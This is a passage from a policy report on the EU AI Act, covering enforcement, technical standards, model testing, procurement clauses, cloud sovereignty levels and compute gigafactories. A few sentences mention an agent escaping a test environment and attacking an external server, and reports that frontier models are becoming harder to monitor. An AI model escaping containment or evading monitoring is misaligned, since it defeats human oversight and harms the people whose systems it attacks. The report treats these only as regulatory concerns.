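These threats can involve far more money than the AI Office could collect in fines. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of five percentage points would add about €26 billion a year in duties if trade stayed the same. The largest possible fine on a developer with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion. American importers would pay part of the tariff, but German carmakers would still lose sales, and they would complain to the German government long before anyone credited the AI Office with making a model safer.

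American pressure has not stopped the rules for frontier models. The Commission published the Code three months after the American objection, and the AI Office used its powers three weeks after it got them. The EU did postpone the high-risk rules, but this is poor evidence that Washington dictated the delay, because European companies had also lobbied for it and the rules would have applied to many of them.

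Starting with the agent incidents is also fairly safe politically for the Commission. Hugging Face is an American company, and the Commission has also sent requests to Chinese and European developers, so the White House would find it hard to call the questions discrimination. A large fine would be more provocative. Reuters reports that EU governments are also discussing a digital levy that would fall mainly on American companies, and a dispute over it could easily spread to AI enforcement.

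### Would the Commission really withdraw a model?

A threat to withdraw a model works only if the developer believes it, and the developer knows that withdrawal would also hurt European hospitals, banks and ministries. But the threat can work even if the developer thinks withdrawal is unlikely. Suppose a developer must spend €0.2 billion on better safeguards, and losing the EU market for six months would cost it €2 billion. It should pay for the safeguards if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above 10%.

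The Commission could more plausibly withdraw only the newest model and leave older ones on sale. If that cost the developer a quarter of its European profit for six months, the loss would be €0.5 billion. The developer would then give in only if it thought the chance of withdrawal was above 40%, a higher threshold than if the Commission threatened to withdraw all its models.

Pressure from one national regulator led OpenAI to change ChatGPT in 2023, both in Europe and worldwide. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI also gave users worldwide a way to keep their conversations out of training.

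Italy suffered little disruption when it lost access to ChatGPT in 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that get around blocks. But ChatGPT was four months old, and few organisations had built it into their daily work. Today the Frankfurt hospital could go back to an older version of its assistant with little trouble. If it lost every model from that developer at once, its doctors would have to write discharge letters by hand until the hospital had tested a replacement.

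The threat is therefore credible against a new model that has close substitutes, but much less credible against a developer's entire range. It also weakens as more customers come to depend on a model, so the AI Office can use it most effectively in the weeks around a launch. But the Office may not receive the developer's full report until after the release.

Withdrawing a model from the European market would not have protected Hugging Face, because an agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a server in Graz whether or not its developer sells anything in Europe. Against this kind of risk, the power to withdraw a model is useful only as pressure, and it gives the Commission no direct control over unreleased models. The Commission could use that pressure to obtain binding commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic on how they contain and monitor the models they test. These commitments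 would probably apply worldwide, because a company would gain little by testing models it plans to sell in Europe more safely than the rest.

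## Who writes the technical standards and tests the models?

Private standards bodies write the technical detail behind the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. For frontier models, the Code of Practice provides this detail. The AI Office can demand access to a model and test it, but has few staff to do so. Britain has no comparable law, yet a British government institute has tested leading models for years, often before their release.

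### From a legal duty to a technical requirement

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" in general terms and left the details to standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems, such as the Frankfurt hospital's triage software. Its maker must manage risks and use suitable data, but the Act does not say which statistical test for bias to run. The European Commission described how standards fill such gaps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

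1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover.
2. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards organisations.
3. Anyone can comment on a finished draft in a public enquiry. The national members then vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
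5. A company that follows the cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers.

The presumption puts the burden of proof on any authority that suspects the triage software breaks the law. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that ignores it has to show by other means that it complies, which few will want to do.

The European Commission requested standards in ten areas, including human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings but do not draft standards or vote. In February 2026 it had seven observers there, five of them from the AI Office. The observers look for problems that would later stop the Commission from citing a standard, such as vague wording or tests that another laboratory could not repeat.

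James Davenport leads one of the committee's working groups. His slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, list draft sections for the Act's article on data, covering how to look for bias in a dataset, measure it and reduce it. Next to "Measures of bias" he wrote "help welcomed". The choice of measure matters because software can pass one reasonable test of bias and fail another. Triage software, for example, could miss the same share of emergencies among men and women but still send many more healthy men than healthy women to the front of the queue.

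### One standard in 41 months

The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The others were still unfinished that month, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

CEN and CENELEC missed both their original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one. The Parliament's researchers say the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, but slides presented to the Council of the EU give August 2026. The later date is more plausible, because the Commission revised its request only in June 2025 and the high-risk rules were then due to apply in August 2026.

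CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) names the late standards among the problems that led to the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules.

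EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to ensure its products comply with the law. The maker of the triage software can use it to organise incident reporting and monitoring after sale. But the standard on accuracy, which matters more directly to a patient with chest pain, is among the unfinished ones.

The Commission could write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. In February it said it had no plans to do so for the AI Act, though it might issue guidance. In October it proposed reforms to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Four years may be acceptable for lifts, but AI models change faster. GPT-4 was the leading model when the Commission requested AI standards, and it was long obsolete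 when the first standard arrived.

### Why Europe did not just adopt the ISO standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. European standards bodies can adopt an international standard in full, and the Commission prefers them to do so where it fits. This saves work and lets a company use the same procedures in Europe and the United States.

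The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the standard defines risk differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which for a company can include losing a contract. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A hospital software company could manage its own risks well by buying insurance without making patients any safer.

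BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the Act's requirements with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and found that neither covers reporting serious incidents or communicating with the authorities. Some other controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are optional even though they correspond to mandatory duties in the Act.

The EU exercised modest influence over technical rules by not simply accepting the international committee's text. The drawback is that a foreign company that already follows the ISO standard must do extra work for Europe.

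### Frontier models have a Code instead

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. The standards now in preparation could apply to a hospital product that contains an American model, but not to the duties of the model's developer regarding the model itself.

Speed is one advantage of the Code of Practice. Its drafters took about nine months, and the AI Office can clarify a passage without waiting for national standards bodies to vote. For example, the European Commission's October study of who should be responsible for risk inside a company interprets the wording and purpose of one commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. AI companies can use the checklist straight away, though it is not legally binding.

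The science of testing models is also less settled. Engineers can test whether a lift cable will hold a given weight, but there is no equally reliable test of whether a model will try to escape from its test environment. A standard that fixed today's best method could protect companies that kept using that method after researchers had found a better one.

But following the Code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that following a cited standard would. A developer might therefore welcome a standard for frontier models and would have good reason to help write it.

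### Who is in the drafting room?

*Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 55% worked for companies (54 members) or consultancies (24). In its questions to the European Commission (2025), the group put academics at 16% and civil society at 9%. Almost a quarter of the company and consultancy members represented US companies, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, which would be about 19 people, or 13% of the 143.

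The Commission has no official figures to compare with these. The committee's internal platform shows which national organisation nominated an expert but not who employs them. In reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which academics, public authorities, civil society and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may be closer than they look. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, only the 54 company employees would count as industry, leaving 62% of the campaigners' list outside it. Whether the consultants should count as industry depends largely on who pays them. Corporate Europe Observatory wants them to disclose their clients, which seems reasonable for people who help write rules with legal effect.

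Campaigners see regulatory capture, in which companies write the rules they must obey. Corporate Europe Observatory says large technology companies favour light rules that are hard to enforce. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* quotes academics who want the Commission to write common specifications through a more open process. They object especially to private committees deciding questions about fundamental rights, because engineering expertise cannot determine how much discrimination a society should accept.

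The Commission replies that the committee needs people who have built AI systems. Applying the conflict-of-interest rules of the Commission's own expert groups would exclude every company that provides AI. Davenport's slides support the argument about expertise, since he was appealing for more people to join. A committee short of volunteers will depend on employers that can afford to lend it staff, which can produce a corporate majority without any plan to capture the committee.

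Groups representing small firms and consumers also work on the standards alongside companies. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and consumer experts helped write EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The EU gives the four official groups for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year, but this covers their work on standards for every kind of product.

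Determining who won the arguments would require comparing successive drafts with each company's comments, not just counting heads, and outsiders cannot see the minutes or the membership list. The European Ombudsman noted in an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the EU's Court of Justice has recognised a public interest in access to finished standards but has not decided whether this extends to the meetings that produce them.

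The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission's review of standards is meaningful, but urges the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Published minutes would help both sides, because they could also show that industry experts had improved a draft.

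The Code's drafting was more public, but it drew the same complaint. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, said large, mostly American companies had "structural advantages" from early on. Moving frontier rules out of JTC 21 therefore did not remove the developers' influence, but it put independent academics in charge of the drafting, and they could listen to a company's objection without needing its vote.

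### Europe's testers and Britain's

Someone also has to check developers' claims. The AI Office's safety staff is small, and Christoph thinks outside evaluators who could test a frontier model are even scarcer. In 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023. That sum is not directly comparable with the value of the European contracts, because the British money was to build a whole organisation and the contracts only supplement the AI Office's own staff. Still, Britain decided early that the state should have its own experts in frontier models. Like the EU, it has no leading frontier AI company of its own, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

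Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute also works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, who know things about real attackers that a market regulator may not.

To measure how well a model can hack, as the institute did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, testers need a version without the usual misuse filters. Otherwise they mostly test the filters. They also need security specialists who can build a practice network and judge what the model did in it. The network's solution can't be on the internet, since the model might have learned it in training.

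Computing power is less of an obstacle than finding specialists who can design the tasks, because a closed model runs on the developer's servers. Suppose testers set 30 hacking tasks and each attempt costs $100 in model use. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, testers who try each task only once have a 90% chance of missing the ability on that task. With 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 12%. The 600 attempts would cost $60,000, which the AI Office could easily afford.

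### Invitation or legal power?

Voluntary access can come earlier, since a developer can show the British institute an unfinished model and fix the problems it finds before launch. The AI Office's right to evaluate a model is clearest once the model is on the European market, and a company may hesitate to show unfinished work to an authority that can fine it. Even after release, the Office needs grounds to order an evaluation. Christoph explains that it can do so when a company's documents are insufficient or the scientific panel raises an alert.

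A developer can also stop inviting the British institute to test its models. When this reportedly happened with Mythos 5.1, the institute had no right to insist on access. This gives the institute a reason to be tactful about a developer's failures, though there is no public evidence that it has softened a finding. The AI Office can demand access from a company that dislikes its conclusions, or from a Chinese developer that would never have invited it. It can also order changes if it finds a serious risk, while the institute can only recommend them.

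Legal power is much less useful if nobody can check developers' answers. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, and it will struggle to judge their replies without testing the models.

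The AI Office could combine voluntary early access with compulsory evaluation after launch. Nothing in the Act stops it from accepting early access that a developer offers, as ENISA has done for defensive work with Mythos 5. A developer that expects a compulsory evaluation might prefer to learn of a problem before launch, if it thinks the Office's testers are good enough to find one.

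## Can public buyers demand safeguards?

Public buyers can ask for test results, audits and notice of changes, and suppliers have good reason to agree because these requests place little burden on them. Buyers have much less power over how a developer trains or restricts a frontier model, because even the whole EU public sector is a small customer.

Governments also use public purchasing to favour European suppliers, which is a different aim from demanding safeguards. Audits and test reports would tell the Frankfurt hospital more about its American model's faults, but the US government could still order the supplier to cut off access. Running an open-weight model on a French cloud would make it hard for the US government to do that, but would give patients no extra protection against the model's mistakes.

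### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give authorities ready-made terms for buying systems such as the hospital's triage software. The OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026) describes a lighter version for less sensitive uses. The Commission calls the high-risk clauses a working document, and IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that both versions are voluntary.

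Under the high-risk clauses, the supplier must test the system before delivery against measures set in advance, on the hospital's premises if the hospital asks. It must also hand over signed test reports, keep logs and correct faults. The hospital can audit the supplier once a year or after a "substantial modification", and can publish the conclusions. It pays for the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, the supplier's reasonable costs.

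These terms suit a system that one company builds from start to finish. They work less well for a product built on another company's frontier model, because they bind only the supplier. If a software firm in Boston supplies a product built on a California developer's model, the auditor can visit the firm's offices but has no right to visit the developer's. The firm must document how it used other companies' pre-trained systems, but it can pass on only what the developer has told it.

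A ministry could go further than the model clauses on each of the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | In the high-risk clauses | What a ministry could add |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Signed test reports on the supplier's system | The developer's safety tests of the underlying model |
| Audit | Yearly, or after a substantial modification | A right to run its own tests on each new version of the model |
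| Model changes | New documents after a substantial modification | 60 days' notice of any update, with the old version available meanwhile |
| Incidents | The supplier must have a reporting procedure | A deadline for telling the buyer |
| Continuity and exit | Handover of data sets and logs | A tested substitute model and help with switching |

Notice of changes may matter most in daily use. A modification counts as "substantial" only if it was not planned in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the clauses or changes the system's purpose. If a developer made its model more cautious about drug doses, the hospital's assistant might leave them out of discharge letters. The Boston firm might not notice the change or might not consider it substantial, and the hospital would then learn of it from its doctors.

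The largest gap in the clauses is that they do not guarantee continued service. They mention security of supply only once, as an item in the supplier's quality management. Even a stronger clause could not override an American export-control order, but it could require the supplier to keep a substitute ready and pay for the switch. That would have helped the businesses whose work stopped mid-task in June.

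Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, criticised an earlier version of the clauses for copying the AI Act's requirements. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, he calls this a "conveyor belt" that carries the Act's shortcomings into public contracts. But the copying has a practical benefit, because a supplier that already prepares documents for the regulator can give the same ones to the hospital.

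### How much is public business worth?

A rough estimate of Europe's purchasing power can start from the €264 billion a year that the EU spends on American proprietary IT, a Commission figure that Inside Global Tech quotes. If public bodies account for 15% of this, 5% of their share pays for AI models, and one developer receives a third of that money, the developer would earn €660 million a year, or about $760 million at $1.15 to the euro.

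*Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $44 billion in spring 2026. If Anthropic were the developer in the example, European public buyers would account for about 1.7% of its revenue.

The three percentages are guesses, but the share stays small even with quite different numbers. If AI models took 20% of public spending on American IT instead of 5%, the share would be 7%. Anthropic's annualised revenue was only $9 billion at the end of 2025, and at the rate it has grown since, the company could replace $760 million of lost business in about three days.

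Public bodies also buy separately, which further weakens their bargaining position. The European Commission wants to negotiate cloud contracts on their behalf and charge an average fee of 2%, which it expects to raise about €6 million a year. That implies joint purchases of about €300 million a year. Even if all of that went to Anthropic, it would be less than 1% of the company's revenue.

A developer has no commercial reason to accept a demand that costs more than the contract is worth. It would do better to give up the European public sector than to add a stricter filter that drove away 2% of its customers worldwide. Giving buyers 60 days' notice of an update costs far less, and a developer that refuses might lose the contract to a rival that agrees. Buyers can therefore expect to get information and advance notice much more easily than changes to the model.

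The Dutch government won more than its size would suggest in a dispute over office software. In 2018 a study for its justice ministry found that Microsoft Office was collecting data about how civil servants used it without properly telling them. Microsoft changed its software and its contract, and in November 2019 announced it would offer the new privacy terms to business customers worldwide. The Dutch had two advantages that a ministry asking for safer AI may lack. They could show that the product probably broke EU data protection law, and the fix did not make the product worse for other customers.

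Better terms did not make Europeans less dependent on Microsoft. The European Commission says data protection enforcement in general had a similar result, leading to stronger contracts and "compliance solutions rather than concrete changes" in Europe's reliance on foreign suppliers. The Commission has therefore turned to rules about who the supplier is.

### Scoring a cloud provider's sovereignty

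The European Commission wrote its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) for buying cloud services for the EU's own institutions. The framework gives each provider a level from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives. At level 0, non-EU parties have exclusive control. At level 2, EU law is enforceable but the service still depends materially on non-EU suppliers. At level 4, the technology and operations are under complete EU control.

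A provider that misses the minimum level for any objective is out. The Commission then ranks the remaining bids partly by a sovereignty score. For each objective, it divides the provider's points by the maximum and multiplies the result by a weight:

- supply chain, 20%;
- strategy, operations and technology, 15% each;
- law, data and AI, and security, 10% each;
- environmental sustainability, 5%.

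A provider with 90% of the points on seven objectives and none on law would score 81%, while a rival with 80% on everything would score 80%. On score alone, the company wholly exposed to foreign law would rank higher, so the minimum levels matter. The Commission gave law a low weight because other parts of the tender already dealt with it.

Four providers won the Commission's sovereign cloud tender in April 2026. According to Barczentewicz, three reached level 3, while the fourth reached only level 2 because it uses S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud.

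The framework's AI criteria cover who develops, trains and hosts a model and whether the customer can audit its use. A provider could therefore get full marks for a European model that readily helps people write malware.

### The Tech Sovereignty Package

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed to put similar levels into law. Its Tech Sovereignty Package consists of two bills, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, and two strategies, on open-source software and on digital technology in energy. RUSI reports that the package's plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years needs about €200 billion, mostly from private investors. The US order against Anthropic came nine days after the launch and strengthened the case for the package more than any of the Commission's own arguments had.

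The bill's definition of cloud services includes AI systems that a provider hosts and operates remotely, as well as storage and computing, according to WSGR Data Advisor. A ministry that uses Claude over the internet would therefore be buying a cloud service. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four levels of assurance, each including the requirements of the levels below it.

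| Level | Who can control the provider | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | An EU-based company, with servers and customer data in the EU |
| 2 | Anyone | Staff in the EU, an independent audit, and barriers to foreign access and interruption |
| 3 | Europeans, or owners from an approved country | Staff who are EU citizens |
| 4 | Europeans only | European control over all software components |

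The hospital's service in Frankfurt might pass level 1 with few changes. Level 2 would be much harder for an American hyperscaler. It would have to show that neither its parent company nor the US government could interrupt the service, read customer data or make it enforce American sanctions. It would also need a plan for replacing foreign software if the vendor failed or a foreign government restricted it. This requirement is close to the continuity clause that the model contract lacks. Hardware does not count at any level, so even a level 4 cloud could run on Nvidia chips.

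To approve a country for level 3, the Commission would have to find, among other things, that the country cannot compel a cloud company to disrupt its service and does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. After June, those findings would be difficult to make about the United States.

The levels can also conflict with safeguards. Even at level 1, customer data has to stay in the EU, including telemetry (technical data a service collects about its use). Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. If its investigators work in California, Anthropic would have to move the investigations to Europe or offer public customers a version with less monitoring. Level 2 would make investigations harder still, because the provider must keep foreign companies from reading customer data at all.

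### Which contracts would the Act cover?

Every public body would need at least level 1. Each government would have a year after the law enters into force to identify activities that help preserve "public order" in sectors such as health, energy, transport and defence. It would assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4, and the Commission could overrule a choice it found inappropriate. An authority that had to change provider would have up to 12 months to do so. Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably estimate how long such a move takes (*Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures*, 2026).

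An authority could ignore the levels if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The first exception could matter for frontier models. For example, a hospital might say that only an American model is accurate enough for its work. But the exception would not apply if the hospital had artificially narrowed its requirements, so it would have to show that patients need the extra accuracy.

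The bill also gives European content a small advantage in tenders for innovative cloud and AI services. Buyers would award points for European software, hardware and research, but these points must be "ancillary and not decisive". The recitals suggest at most 15 points out of 120, according to Inside Global Tech. A European bidder with all 15 could beat an American bidder with none if it trailed by less than 15 points on everything else. Bidders would earn no points under this heading for safer models, though buyers could add their own criteria.

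The European Parliament and the national governments have yet to agree on the bill. Members of the Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November 2026 (Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026)). Before the bill was proposed, France wanted strict limits on foreign providers, while the Nordic and Baltic countries and the Netherlands reportedly preferred to manage the risks, according to Barczentewicz.

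Adoption was planned for the end of 2027. If the EU meets that date, governments would finish their assessments around the end of 2028, and the Frankfurt hospital might have until late 2029 to move. The hospital could put a notice clause in its next contract.

### American law and data in Frankfurt

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, wherever the servers are. Buying from a European subsidiary does not protect the data if the American parent can access it. The Commission's 2025 framework lists this law, along with China's cybersecurity law, as a reason to lower a provider's score.

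Encryption is the usual protection. If only the hospital holds the keys, the cloud company has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for stored records but not for an AI assistant, because a patient's file normally has to be decrypted before the model can summarise it. Specialised hardware can shield the text from the cloud company during processing, but the hospital then has to trust the hardware's maker.

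European ownership does not fully protect data either. Barczentewicz cites *King v. OVH*, in which a Canadian order required the disclosure of data that the French cloud company OVH held in Europe. The bill tries to address such cases at level 2, which requires a European provider to separate itself legally and technically from its foreign subsidiaries. A foreign court may not accept the separation, but it would at least be harder for a subsidiary to hand over data.

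Ruohonen and colleagues propose measuring a system's exposure by multiplying three values, each from 0 to 1: the share of its components in one cloud, the difficulty of leaving that cloud, and the reach of foreign law. If half of the hospital's system runs on an American cloud, with 0.9 for difficulty and 0.8 for foreign law, its exposure is 0.36. Good exit terms in the contract might halve the exposure by reducing the difficulty to 0.45. They would not change the reach of American law, which depends on who controls the provider.

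### The case against buying European

Barczentewicz's brief is the most detailed criticism of the sovereignty agenda. He works for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank that takes money from companies, some with an interest in the issue. He argues that a ban on non-European providers would hurt European users most, because they would lose access to Claude, GPT and Gemini while their competitors abroad kept it. He would rather the EU sped up permits for data centres, expanded the electricity grid and deepened its capital markets.

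The Commission's proposal, published two weeks after his brief, is much milder than the ban he feared. It does not stop private companies from using American models, and it makes exceptions for public bodies without a good alternative. His warning still applies to public services at levels 3 and 4, which could lose the best models. But less than four weeks after his brief, an American order cut Europeans off from two of those models, so keeping American suppliers does not guarantee access either.

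The brief's own figures support a narrower conclusion about cost. The brief cites a ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which few European providers reach the upper tiers for AI computing. At equal hourly prices, breakdowns and delays make training a large model about 15% more expensive on a third-tier ("Silver") cluster than on a second-tier ("Gold") one. For inference, the difference is less than 1%. A preference for European clouds could therefore raise costs for a company like Mistral when it trains a model, but the quality of the cluster would hardly affect costs for a hospital that only runs a model.

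European providers say they can match American prices on comparable services, according to RUSI. RUSI also warns that protection from foreign competition could make these providers less efficient. The 15-point cap limits this risk in ordinary tenders, but at level 4 European providers would compete only with each other.

Critics also object to the bill on trade grounds. The European Parliament's researchers report that these critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The EU and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which forbids governments from treating a locally established supplier worse because it is foreign-owned, in the contracts the agreement covers. It allows exceptions for essential security and for measures necessary to protect public order, which may be why the bill uses the words "public order"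 so often. The EU can also point out that the United States restricts its own agencies' choice of cloud services through a scheme called FedRAMP, though it mainly concerns security.

Other critics think the bill would change too little. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the bill to preserve the status quo, partly because the public-order test leaves many public services outside the stricter levels. If the Parliament widened the test to cover more of these services, the law would be harder to defend under the trade agreement.

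Some "sovereign" services also run on American technology. European cloud associations called the award to S3NS, whose service is based on Google's technology, "sovereignty washing", and they could say the same of SAP's German offer on Microsoft's cloud. Rating services by level partly addresses this problem, since the Commission openly rated S3NS lower than the other winners. S3NS still won a share of the contract because level 2 was enough for that tender. A hospital that needs protection against an American cut-off would have to set a higher minimum level, then check whether any provider that meets it offers a model good enough for its doctors.

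## What will the EU's public compute money buy?

The money will mainly buy computing time in data centres that private consortia must first pay to build. The headline investment is €30 billion, but the EU has so far committed only about €1 billion, which national governments have to match. At €2 per chip-hour, the combined €2 billion would rent AI computing power roughly equal to that of JUPITER, the EU's most powerful supercomputer, for five years. The new sites could make Europe's access to AI more secure, but they would give the EU no extra say over how American developers test or restrict their models.

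### From supercomputers to gigafactories

EuroHPC has 38 participating states. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists 12 supercomputers as already in place, including Alice Recoque in France. That count is slightly premature, because Alice Recoque is expected in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful systems and can do about as much AI work as 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

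EuroHPC also oversees 19 AI factories in 16 countries, which represent an investment of €2.6 billion. These centres are linked to its supercomputers and give start-ups and small firms free support. Users apply for time on the supercomputers through access calls. This suits a research project with an end date much better than an AI assistant that a hospital needs to use every day. The EU also wants to train a large European model on these machines.

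In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. An informal call for ideas drew 76 expressions of interest, which required little of the senders. Regulation 2026/150, in force since January 2026, then gave EuroHPC JU the power to support gigafactories. Governments could either pay part of the construction cost or promise to buy computing time, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC JU first planned to let each bidder choose, but the final tender offers only the promise to buy.

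### Two sizes of site

The tender opened on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide it into one lot for medium-sized sites and another for large ones. Each site would open at part of its final size and expand if the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, provides the money.

| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
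| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum power at full size | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| Bids due | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The chip counts are in "H100-equivalents". The H100 dates from 2022 and is only a unit of measurement here, since EuroHPC wants bidders to install the newest chips they can get.

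Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists the countries taking part in each lot. Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are candidates for the four medium sites, with eight other states contributing money. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are candidates for the three large sites. The other nine member states, including the Netherlands, have not signed.

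Bids for both lots were originally due on 12 November. EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that it did so after receiving no offers. The lack of offers is limited evidence of disinterest, because three weeks remained and companies rarely submit a bid worth billions early. On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for medium sites again, to February. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that governments needed time to finish their national budgets and submit financial commitments. These commitments are necessary because the EU pays only if a state at least matches its contribution.

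Each consortium has up to 18 months after signing its contract to open its site. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target for starting operations, but the medium sites could now open as late as autumn 2028. The expansion may take another 12 months once the money is available, so the sites will probably not reach full size before 2029.

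### The known contenders

In early December, it was still unclear which consortia had met the deadline for large sites. Spain's plan to build at Móra la Nova in Catalonia is the most detailed. TIC's en la Web's *719 millones para la gigafactoría* (2026), a blog post citing El País, says the Spanish cabinet approved €719 million for the project in June. The state would own 48% of the company, and the telecoms group Telefónica, the builder ACS and the bank Santander would each own just under 16%. So part of the "private" investment in gigafactories may also be public money.

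In September, Spain's bid for a European AI gigafactory was far from meeting the EU's deadlines, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reports that the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the site only about two weeks before bids were due.

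Portugal wants a site in the port of Sines and has set aside up to €200 million for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). In Germany, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, which belongs to the owner of Lidl, as contenders. The German cloud company Polarise (2026) said it intended to bid with a consortium.

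Bidders for medium sites have until February to bid. One Nordic-Baltic group that plans to bid consists of Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the AI cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the Estonian energy-storage company Skeleton (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). It would spread its chips over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Evertiq, *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics*, 2026), but at least one of its sites must reach 75,000 chips. France has promised to buy €100 million of computing time from a site in France, where the cloud company Scaleway leads a consortium called AION.

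### Paying by the hour

Under this tender, the consortium raises the money and builds the site. Governments start paying only after the site passes a technical audit, and then pay for five years. With a construction subsidy, they would pay before knowing whether the site works. Their promise to pay helps the consortium borrow, because banks lend more readily to a company that already has a reliable customer.

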